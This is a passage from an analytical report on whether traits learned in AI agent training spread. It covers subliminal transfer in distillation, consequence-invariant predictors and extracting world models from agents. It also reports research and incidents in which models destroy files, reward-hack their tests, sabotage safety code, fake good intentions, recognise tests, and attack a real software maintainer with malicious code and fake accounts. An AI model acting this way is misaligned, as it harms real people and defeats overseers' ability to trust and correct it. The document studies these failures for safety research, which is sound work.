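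The closest experiment with an agent's records is in Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*. They trained a teacher to delete files and accounts when milder options were available. The teacher then produced 400 records of harmless tasks, such as listing directories, and the team discarded every record that mentioned deletion or anything similar. A student trained on the remaining records chose a destructive action first in 35.5% of ambiguous cases, compared with 1.2% for the original model. In a test that executed the commands, 33.9% of the student's episodes ended with something irreversibly destroyed, compared with 6.4% of the original model's.

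Hidden transfer does not explain all of these results. In the first test, students of a teacher that preferred reversible actions also became more destructive, so part of the increase was a general effect of this kind of training. Results ranged from 8.8% to 59.8% across training runs. Some transfer also occurred between a Llama teacher and a Qwen student, which have different starting weights, so the records probably contained ordinary clues as well. In one run, the filter removed 84% of the biased teacher's records, and the remaining ones may have revealed the teacher's bias.

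### Whether simulator records could carry a trait

In these experiments, the student learns to produce what the teacher produced. A world model trained on simulator records usually learns to predict the simulator's next observation instead, and receives the agent's action only as an input. For example, the friction formula determines how far a block slides, whatever the agent prefers. The loss doesn't pull the model's outputs toward the agent's, so the geometric argument doesn't apply.

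It does apply if the model also learns to predict actions. World-action models do this, and so does a language model trained on complete transcripts of an agent's work in a sandbox. Developers can exclude the agent's own words from the loss. Nief and colleagues cite a study that eliminated the effect with a similar step, masking the places where teacher and student would have given different numbers.

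Simulated users could also pass traits on to the predictor. A simulated customer's words are observations, so the predictor learns to produce them. If the same base model plays the customer and later becomes the predictor, the conditions are much like those in the owl experiment.

An agent also influences the records by selecting which situations enter them, and selection alone can transfer a bias. Feng and colleagues describe logit-linear selection, in which the teacher writes none of the training data. The method starts with existing pairs of answers, one marked as preferred, and keeps the pairs where an instruction expressing the bias would most increase the teacher's preference for the marked answer. A student trained on these pairs can acquire the bias. The comparison with simulator records is loose because the student still learns to favour particular answers, but the result is a reason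 to include records from random or scripted actions.

Developers can avoid most of these problems by saving the records, discarding every network that helped collect them, and training a new predictor from random weights, with actions used only as inputs. The new predictor doesn't share the agent's starting weights and has never been trained on the agent's losses. Developers don't have to run the simulator again. Retraining from random weights is harder for a predictor based on a large language model, because it would mean repeating the language model's original training. A different base model may be the best available substitute.

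### Adding a goal and a planner

Retraining from scratch doesn't stop anyone from building an agent around the finished predictor. Bengio and colleagues argued in 2025 that dangerous agency requires intelligence, goals and affordances (ways of acting on the world). A predictor supplies the intelligence, and a user can supply the rest by adding a planner, a goal and a connection to a machine.

The rebuilt agent would pursue the user's goal, not the deleted agent's. The danger therefore comes from what the predictor can do, not from how developers trained it, and a Scientist AI has the same problem. The danger grows as the predictor gets better at forecasting the effects of interventions, because a planner's choices are only as good as the forecasts it compares.

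In the 2026 version of the guardrail Bengio and colleagues propose, the system estimates the probability of a specified harm if it releases an answer and if it doesn't. It withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm, ln(p/(1 − p)), by a set amount or more. For example, raising the probability from 0.1% to 1% increases the log-odds by 2.3.

A planner's questions are hard to catch this way because each answer alone barely changes the chance of harm. If 10,000 answers each raise the log-odds of harm by 0.001, and the effects add up, a one-in-a-million chance becomes about 2%. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that individually acceptable answers can combine like this, and leave the safety of agents built around the predictor to future work.

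### Consequence-invariant training

A predictor might also acquire a goal during its own training, if the training rewarded it for the effects of its answers. The 2026 paper therefore forbids rewarding, penalizing or ranking a predictor because of the consequences of deploying its answers, whether those consequences are real, predicted or desired. This applies to the training objective, the rule for updating the weights and the rule for choosing which saved version to release. The predictor can still learn to forecast consequences, including those of its own answers.

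An example in the paper shows that rewarding accuracy after deployment would not be enough. A number z starts at 0 and moves up or down by 1 at each step. The chance of moving up equals whatever the predictor forecasts, as long as the forecast is between 25% and 75%, so every forecast in that range is correct because the predictor made it. A predictor with the goal of bringing z to 10 could forecast 75% whenever z was below 10 and 25% whenever it was above. On average z would reach 10 in 20 steps and then stay near it, and the forecasts would pass any test of accuracy.

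The formal version of the requirement uses symmetry. Imagine relabelling the possible futures without changing the past or the probability that each future had before training. Swapping heads and tails in all future coin tosses is one example. If σ is such a relabelling and σQ is the predictor Q with its questions relabelled in the same way, the objective J must satisfy

J(Q) = J(σQ)

An objective with a bonus for making heads more likely would fail this test, because the relabelled predictor would make tails more likely and lose the bonus. Each training update must also have this symmetry.

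The ideal predictor, which gives the correct Bayesian probabilities for its data, has this symmetry too. In the example with z, one relabelling is a mirror that swaps up and down. A predictor with the symmetry must therefore satisfy

forecast of "up" at z = 1 − forecast of "up" at −z

If the model forecasts 75% at z = 5, it must forecast 25% at z = −5. So it can't push z toward 10 from both points, as steering toward 10 would require.

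The symmetry doesn't rule out every goal. Pushing z toward 0 from both sides, for instance, satisfies the equation. The argument also assumes that every possible set of forecasts was equally likely beforehand. Outside such examples, suitable relabellings may be hard to find. For example, there is no obvious way to turn a future in which people switch a system off into an equally likely one in which they don't, while leaving the past unchanged.

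### A bound on dangerous predictors

The requirement applies to training, not to every network that training produces. A half-trained network makes lopsided errors by chance, and some of them could amount to steering. The paper's main theorem limits how likely this is:

probability that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

A predictor is dangerous if, even behind the guardrail, it would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than an acceptable amount compared with never answering. When randomly initialized predictors are grouped by their loss, R is the largest share of dangerous ones in any group. C is the most that training can multiply the dangerous share of any group. After training, the dangerous share of every group, and therefore of all predictors, is at most C × R. If R were one in a trillion and C were 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor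 would be at most one in a billion.

Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In their example, a predictor screens a chatbot's replies and would have to approve 100 harmful ones for each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000.

They offer this only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But the illustration is reassuring almost entirely because it treats errors as independent. One misconception could cause every error at once. For example, a predictor that underestimates the harm of flattery could approve flattering replies to everybody. If 1% of predictors in a group had that misconception, R would be at least 1%.

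They expect C to be small because training contains no signal that points toward dangerous predictors, but the theorem assumes a limit on C rather than deriving one. Nobody can calculate C or R directly. Finding many dangerous predictors with similar losses would disprove a hoped-for value of R, but failing to find them would not prove it right.

The theorem also doesn't cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes from too little data or computation, or interactions between several predictors. It requires that nobody has chosen the data to steer the result. Bengio and colleagues add that the formal symmetry is hard to check from a predictor's answers, and that its exact relation to the informal requirement is an open question.

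### Applying the requirement to simulator training

Bengio and colleagues distinguished Scientist AI from a reinforcement-learning agent trained in a simulator partly by its lack of a reward. Scientist AI also maintains many theories, keeps no state between questions and answers questions of any kind, not only those about how to reach a goal. A predictor left over from the warehouse pipeline could be stateless and answer any question, but it would need a different training method to maintain many theories. Without such a method, a planner could find what the 2025 paper calls "false treasures", high rewards that exist only in the model.

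Neither paper applies the consequence-invariance requirement to world models trained in simulators, so the analysis of the following three cases is this report's own.

Training on a frozen simulator dataset can satisfy the requirement. Developers collect the records, stop the agent, train a predictor to reduce prediction error, and choose the version with the lowest error on held-out records. The agent's reward influenced which records exist, but developers never used it to score a predictor. Choosing the version that helps a planner succeed most often would break the requirement, because the planner's success is a consequence of using the predictions.

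The 2026 design also separates facts from claims, and it treats a simulator's result as the output of a computation. "The simulated block slid 1.33 m" is true even if the real friction differs from the simulated friction. The predictor would still have to infer how a real block behaves.

It is less clear whether the 2026 paper rules out a curiosity loop inside the simulator. In Plan2Explore, disagreement between the model's predictions determines where the explorer goes, and so what the model learns next, although each update still rewards the model only for accuracy. The 2026 paper excludes loops in which a model's own deployed outputs generate its training signal, but use inside a simulator may not count as deployment.

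Selection between models is a more definite risk. Suppose developers run two curiosity loops and keep the model with the lower error on its own data. If one model's networks agree too early, its explorer will stop trying new pushes, and the model will have the lower error because it is tested only on familiar ones. The developers will then have selected it for its effect on the simulated environment. Testing both models on the same fixed set of pushes removes this advantage. If the developers then train a new predictor on the saved records, it learns from a fixed dataset instead of a running loop.

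A loop that includes the real world can break the requirement even if nobody sets a reward. Suppose a warehouse tries two predictors for a month each and keeps the more accurate one. One always forecasts one metre, and its errors are tiny because workers respond to its forecasts by placing a bumper at that distance.

The warehouse can still learn from that month, since Bengio and colleagues allow later observations in the dataset for a new training run. The records must include the published forecast as a possible cause of the result. The warehouse could compare the predictors fairly on pushes for which nobody saw a forecast.

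### Reading a predictor out of an agent

Instead of deleting an agent and keeping its model, developers could try to extract a model from the agent's behaviour. Richens and colleagues, who proved that broadly competent agents contain accurate models of their environments, give a procedure for doing this. To find the probability that a certain push sends a block past a line, the steps are roughly these:

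1. Offer the agent a choice of two goals for n repetitions of the push: the block passes the line at most r times, or it passes more than r times.
2. See which goal the agent's action pursues.
3. Start with r = 0 and increase it until the agent switches from "more than r" to "at most r".

A perfect agent switches at the median number of successes. Suppose the true probability is 0.7 and n is 10. The block has a 65% chance of passing more than 6 times, so at r = 6 the agent chooses "more than 6". It has a 62% chance of passing at most 7 times, so at r = 7 the agent switches to "at most 7". That places the probability between 7/11 and 8/11, or about 0.64 and 0.73. The procedure needs only the policy's response to each pair of goals, so nobody has to carry out the pushes.

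Real agents make mistakes, which blur the point where they switch. The theorem's error bound allows for this, but the bound is least useful for rare events. If an accident has a one-in-a-thousand chance, and the agent can handle sequences of 51 sub-goals with a success rate at most 10% short of the best possible, the error can be as large as 0.0067, more than six times the probability. Reducing the bound to 0.0001 would require an agent competent at sequences of about 222,000 sub-goals.

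Richens and colleagues tested a simplified procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions, but the procedure still recovered the probabilities with a low average error. The error shrank as the agents learned to handle longer sequences, roughly halving when the length quadrupled.

Richens and colleagues see this as a way to supply models for safety proposals that rely on passive predictors. The extracted model would be a table of probabilities, with none of the agent's weights and no goal. But if the agent was trained in a simulator, its developers could get the same probabilities by running the simulator. Extraction would be more valuable for an agent that had learned in the real world, but that agent would already have acted outside the sandbox.

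The procedure also needs an agent that accepts many goals, which excludes one trained only to turn a cube. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) suggests that even general agents may need accurate models only of the transitions that decide whether they succeed. The extracted model could therefore be inaccurate about other transitions.

Even accurate transition probabilities may not be enough to answer causal questions. If a tank's pressure and its gauge reading always change in the same time step, the probabilities can predict both without showing which causes the other. They wouldn't be enough to predict what happens if somebody forces the needle, unless forcing it was one of the agent's possible actions.

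The guarantee also depends on the agent pursuing the goals it receives. If an agent with a hidden goal recognized the extraction questions and deliberately chose the wrong options, the competence assumption would fail, and the developers could get a false model with no warning that it was false.

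## Whether behaviour learned in a sandbox stays there

Developers of large language models usually don't separate the predictor from the agent. They train a network by reinforcement learning in software sandboxes, rewarding it when its code passes tests or it completes a task, and then release the same network to act for customers. The sandbox confines the network's actions during training, but the released network keeps the behaviour it learned there.

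### Why training gives no reason to reach outside

Suppose a coding agent practises in a sandbox that intercepts every email. Emailing a stranger earns nothing, because the email never arrives and the reward depends only on the tests. In general, training maximizes

J(π) = average total reward of policy π over episodes in the sandbox

and nothing that happens outside the sandbox appears in J. So training gives the agent no incentive to acquire money or influence in the real world, provided that the sandbox is sealed and nothing outside it can change the rewards.

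*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) turned this argument into a theorem about a hypothetical system called BoMAI. BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types back a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. Opening the door ends the episode, and any remaining steps earn nothing. BoMAI chooses its actions to maximize the reward for the current episode only. Those rewards are fixed before the operator can carry anything into the outside world, so power over the outside world is of no use to BoMAI.

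However, BoMAI has to learn where its rewards come from, and it could learn the wrong theory. Perhaps the reward is the number the operator types, or perhaps it is whatever number the computer's memory ends up holding. Both theories fit the evidence if nobody has ever tampered with the memory, but under the second, events after the door opens could still matter. Cohen and colleagues therefore give each theory a starting weight proportional to

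β^ℓ

where ℓ is the memory the theory needs to simulate an episode and β is a number between 0 and 1. A theory in which outside events affect the rewards has to keep track of those events, which should take extra memory. With β = 0.5, twenty extra cells of memory reduce a theory's weight by a factor of about a million.

According to the theorem, the chance that BoMAI keeps returning to dangerous theories approaches 0 as β approaches 0. A human mentor chooses the actions in exploratory episodes, which become rarer over time. BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would.

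The proof assumes that a dangerous theory, once it is accurate enough, always needs more memory than the true one. The empirical support for this is thin. Cohen and colleagues found that memory use rose with the size of the environment among the better agents on a public leaderboard. BoMAI is also impossible to run, because its candidate theories must include a full simulation of the real world. The theorem also doesn't give the number of episodes BoMAI would need.

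For anyone releasing a language model, the more important limitation is that the theorem applies to BoMAI only while it stays in its box and people carry its answers out. It doesn't cover taking the trained network out of the box and giving it inputs that no episode contained.

Jacob Cannell's essay *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* (2022) proposes using sealed simulations to develop agents that would eventually operate outside them. Researchers would build agents with something like human empathy, raise them in simulated worlds, observe how they treat one another and keep refining the designs that behave best. The worlds would contain no information about ours, so the agents would not know that anyone was testing them and would have no reason to behave well just to impress observers.

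Language models can't meet that condition, because they learn from internet text that discusses simulations and AI tests at length. An agent that did meet it would have to learn about our world before it could do useful work here. By the time it started work, it would know much more than it did when it passed the test, and it might behave differently.

### What the reward leaves undecided

The formula for J also shows where the argument for confinement stops. If two policies π and π′ choose the same actions in every situation the sandbox can produce, then

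J(π) = J(π′)

whatever they do elsewhere. Training gives the network no reason to reach outside the sandbox, but it gives it no reason to hold back either.

One coding agent might learn to fix programs so that they pass their tests, while another learns to get a passing result by any available means. In a sandbox where nobody can edit the tests, the two behave identically and earn the same reward, so no amount of further training there would distinguish them. The second agent may edit the tests once it works in a company where they are ordinary files.

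How the network behaves in new situations depends partly on what it learned before sandbox training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about how an AI should behave, then fine-tuned them for good behaviour. Two models with identical fine-tuning could adopt different values, depending on which documents they had been trained on first. A developer who inspected only the fine-tuning could not have predicted the difference.

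A separately trained predictor also has to extrapolate beyond its records, but a wrong forecast has no effect until somebody acts on it, whereas a released agent acts on its own extrapolations.

### Tricks that work only in the simulator

Reinforcement learning often finds mistakes in a simulator that its builders missed. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider et al., 2019) describes a well-known early case, OpenAI's game of hide-and-seek. Two teams of simulated agents went through six phases of strategy, each a response to the other team's latest one. Hiders learned to build shelters from movable boxes, and seekers learned to get over the walls with ramps.

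Some of the strategies depended on faulty physics. Seekers learned to stand on a box, grip it and move it across the floor, so they could ride it to a shelter and drop in. Hiders learned to get rid of a ramp by pushing it through the outer wall at the right angle.

Tricks that exploit errors in a simulator's physics, such as riding boxes, stay in the simulator because real boxes and walls don't behave that way. A robot that tried to ride a box would just stand on it. The tricks are a bigger problem for a predictor trained separately on records of the games, because riding boxes won games, so the agents did it often, and the predictor would learn that boxes can be ridden. An agent that seeks reward can therefore fill the training data with the simulator's worst errors. Developers could look for these errors by replaying the highest-reward action sequences in a second simulator with a different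 physics engine and discarding any whose results differ.

Cheating on software tasks is more likely to carry over. A badly written test in a sandbox is the same kind of thing as a badly written test at a company, so a trick that passes one may well pass the other.

### Cheating that spread to other misconduct

Anthropic studied what else a model learns when it learns to cheat, in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025). Reward hacking means earning the reward without doing the task, such as making a test report success for a program that doesn't work. The experiment had three steps:

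1. Give a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, for example by training it on documents that describe them.
2. Train it by reinforcement learning in programming environments from Anthropic's real training runs, chosen because cheating was possible there.
3. Test it for kinds of misconduct that the training never rewarded.

The model's scores for other misconduct rose at about the same time as it learned to cheat. When the team asked it to work on code for AI safety research, including code from this project, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of cases. When they asked it a simple question about its goals, it faked good intentions in about half of its answers, judging by its private reasoning.

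After ordinary safety training on chat conversations, the model behaved well in chat but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. Three other measures were more effective: stopping the cheating, making the safety training more varied, and telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. With the third measure, the model cheated in more than 99% of episodes, but its other misconduct fell by 75 to 90%.

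The third result suggests that the network generalized from what its cheating implied as well as from the cheating itself. Using the trick is compliance when the instructions permit it, but otherwise it is a minor breach of trust, and the network became more likely to commit other breaches.

This is the clearest evidence that behaviour learned in a sandbox can spread beyond it. It is weaker evidence of how often that happens, because the team supplied the information about cheating and chose environments that allowed it. The other misconduct also appeared in tests, not in work for customers.

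The finding applies directly to a developer who takes a network trained this way and releases it as a "predictor" by restricting it to answering questions. It probably doesn't apply to a new network that receives the agent's actions only as inputs, because nothing rewards that network for cheating. (A network that learns to write the agent's words could still pick up its traits.)

The cheating would also damage a new predictor if the records contained test results but not whether the programs worked, because the predictor would learn to forecast only test results. Suppose 1,000 of the agent's programs passed their tests, 400 of them by cheating. If the predictor correctly forecast that similar programs would pass, a user who took this to mean that they would work would be wrong about 40% of them. Recording results from a second set of tests as well, which the agent never saw, would give the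 predictor better data to learn from.

### Real targets in a test of hacking skill

In July 2026, models being tested by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, directed conduct that suited an exercise at real people. AISI had given several models a cybersecurity challenge to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The models had internet access, as was normal for AISI's tests at the time, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that its model Claude Mythos 5 did so in 9 of 43 runs.

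In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. During the run, Mythos 5 described the people it was targeting as characters in the exercise. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted.

The model may therefore have made an honest mistake, and might have stopped if it had known that the maintainer was real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this at AISI by replaying the incident without internet access. They took a summary of the model's work until just before it submitted the code, and added statements indicating in various ways that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise and that the internet was real. They then let the model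 continue for up to 50 turns while another system made up the responses. In separate runs, they asked the model directly whether an attack would be in scope and whether it would hurt anyone.

With about four added statements, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would be out of scope and would harm a real person. It still attacked in every run, even with 16 statements. Only an explicit instruction not to attack greatly reduced the attacks, to 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models in this part of the study, from both Anthropic and OpenAI, frequently attacked in situations where they answered, when asked, that attacking would cause harm.

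Järviniemi and colleagues call the pattern motivated reasoning. They identified 15 kinds of invalid argument that models gave about the maintainer, and all of them supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. For instance, Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants. Human programmers use such files too, so the file was no evidence either way. Mythos 5 gave more of these arguments than less capable models from the same company, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them.

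The team then ran eight models through 100 other simulated challenges to see whether the incident was a freak event:

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason given when it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
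| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The last column makes GPT-5.5's score less reassuring than Opus 5.5's, because a more capable model might get past the obstacles.

The newer Claude models appear to behave much better than Mythos 5, but they also considered far more often that they might be in a test of their alignment. Mythos 5 did so in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better conduct and how much from recognizing tests. If recognition explains it, the good conduct is itself a habit that may stay in the sandbox.

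GPT-6 Astra's result is hard to interpret for the opposite reason. In 89% of runs it correctly said that the responses it received were fabricated, so it might have acted differently on the real internet. But believing that a situation is simulated doesn't always make a model behave worse. In the fictional dilemmas of Anthropic's *agentic misalignment* research, the company's model misbehaved more when it said the situation was real than when it said it was a test.

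The AISI investigation covers only cybersecurity challenges, and the team had no information about how the models were trained. Its suggestion that training favours finishing the task over weighing the consequences is therefore a hypothesis, and the incident doesn't show that a habit learned in a particular sandbox caused the attack. But it does show that a model that says people are real won't reliably treat them as real.

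A mistake about whether a model is sandboxed can be enough to cause trouble. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. In each case, Claude gained unauthorized access to real systems. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as severe, so these failures were rare. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes these incidents and the AISI one to weak operational security, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for a narrow task.

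### Answers and actions from the same network

AISI's researchers used Mythos 5 as a predictor when they asked it direct questions. Given enough evidence, it correctly predicted that an attack would harm a real person, but it acted without regard to that prediction. This gives some support to predictor-only deployment, which would keep the model's predictions but not its actions, because its predictions were better than its actions.

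The support is limited, because the task also distorted the answers. When it had less evidence, Mythos 5 argued that the maintainer was simulated, a conclusion that allowed it to carry on. It also gave that answer more often the further it got into the task, although the evidence hadn't changed. So asking an agent's network a question doesn't make it an impartial predictor, at least not in the middle of a task.

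A separately trained predictor isn't trying to complete the task, so it shouldn't have this source of bias unless it has learned to write the agent's reasoning. AISI's replay didn't include such a predictor.

### Training that stays narrow

Other research finds that trained behaviour often fails to spread, even when developers want it to. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop a Claude model from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas reduced misconduct only from 22% to 15%.

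The team then generated examples in which the AI also explained its ethical reasons. Misconduct fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with a larger set of examples. But training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misconduct in separate audits of other situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had this kind of training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

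Training examples that looked less like the test worked better. In one dataset, a human user faced the dilemma and the AI gave advice. Training on it matched the best result on the test with 1/28 as much data, and the model also did better in the audit. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and stories about admirable AIs reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail.

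Kutasov and colleagues trace the original misconduct mainly to the earlier safety training, nearly all of which was chat without the tools that an agent uses. Good behaviour in chat didn't carry over to work with tools. Listing some tools in the chat exercises improved the model's behaviour as an agent, even though the exercises never required them. The researchers don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that reward cheating.

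Later work supports the more pessimistic of these results. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. After the blackmail problem had largely gone away, a follow-up on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog explored other simulated workplaces and found agents altering records and mislabelling a transcript.

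### Why cheating spread and good conduct didn't

In these studies, bad behaviour seems to carry over from the sandbox while good behaviour does not, partly because the two are held to different standards. Sabotage in 12% of cases counts as an alarming spread, while a drop in misconduct from 22% to 15% counts as a failure of good behaviour to spread. Both standards are reasonable for safety, since even a little sabotage is too much and good conduct has to hold almost everywhere, but they make the two effects look more different than they are.

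The studies also suggest that how a behaviour generalizes depends on the meaning that training attaches to it. Cheating spread when the model had no permission to cheat, but mostly didn't when it had permission. Refusing to blackmail spread poorly when the model learned it from examples alone, and better when the model learned the reasons for refusing. This explanation is only a hypothesis, and Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully explain why their methods work. If it is right, developers who want to judge what a network will carry out of a sandbox need to know what the instructions permitted and what the network had learned beforehand, as well as which actions earned reward.

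For a separately trained predictor, the findings about conduct matter less than the general lesson about narrow training. A predictor has to express uncertainty where it lacks evidence, but it could learn to do so only for the kinds of question it was trained on. For example, it might give suitably wide forecasts for unfamiliar floors in simulated warehouses but be confidently wrong about an unfamiliar drug. Developers can check for this by keeping whole categories of question out of training and testing the predictor on them, as Anthropic's audits did for conduct.
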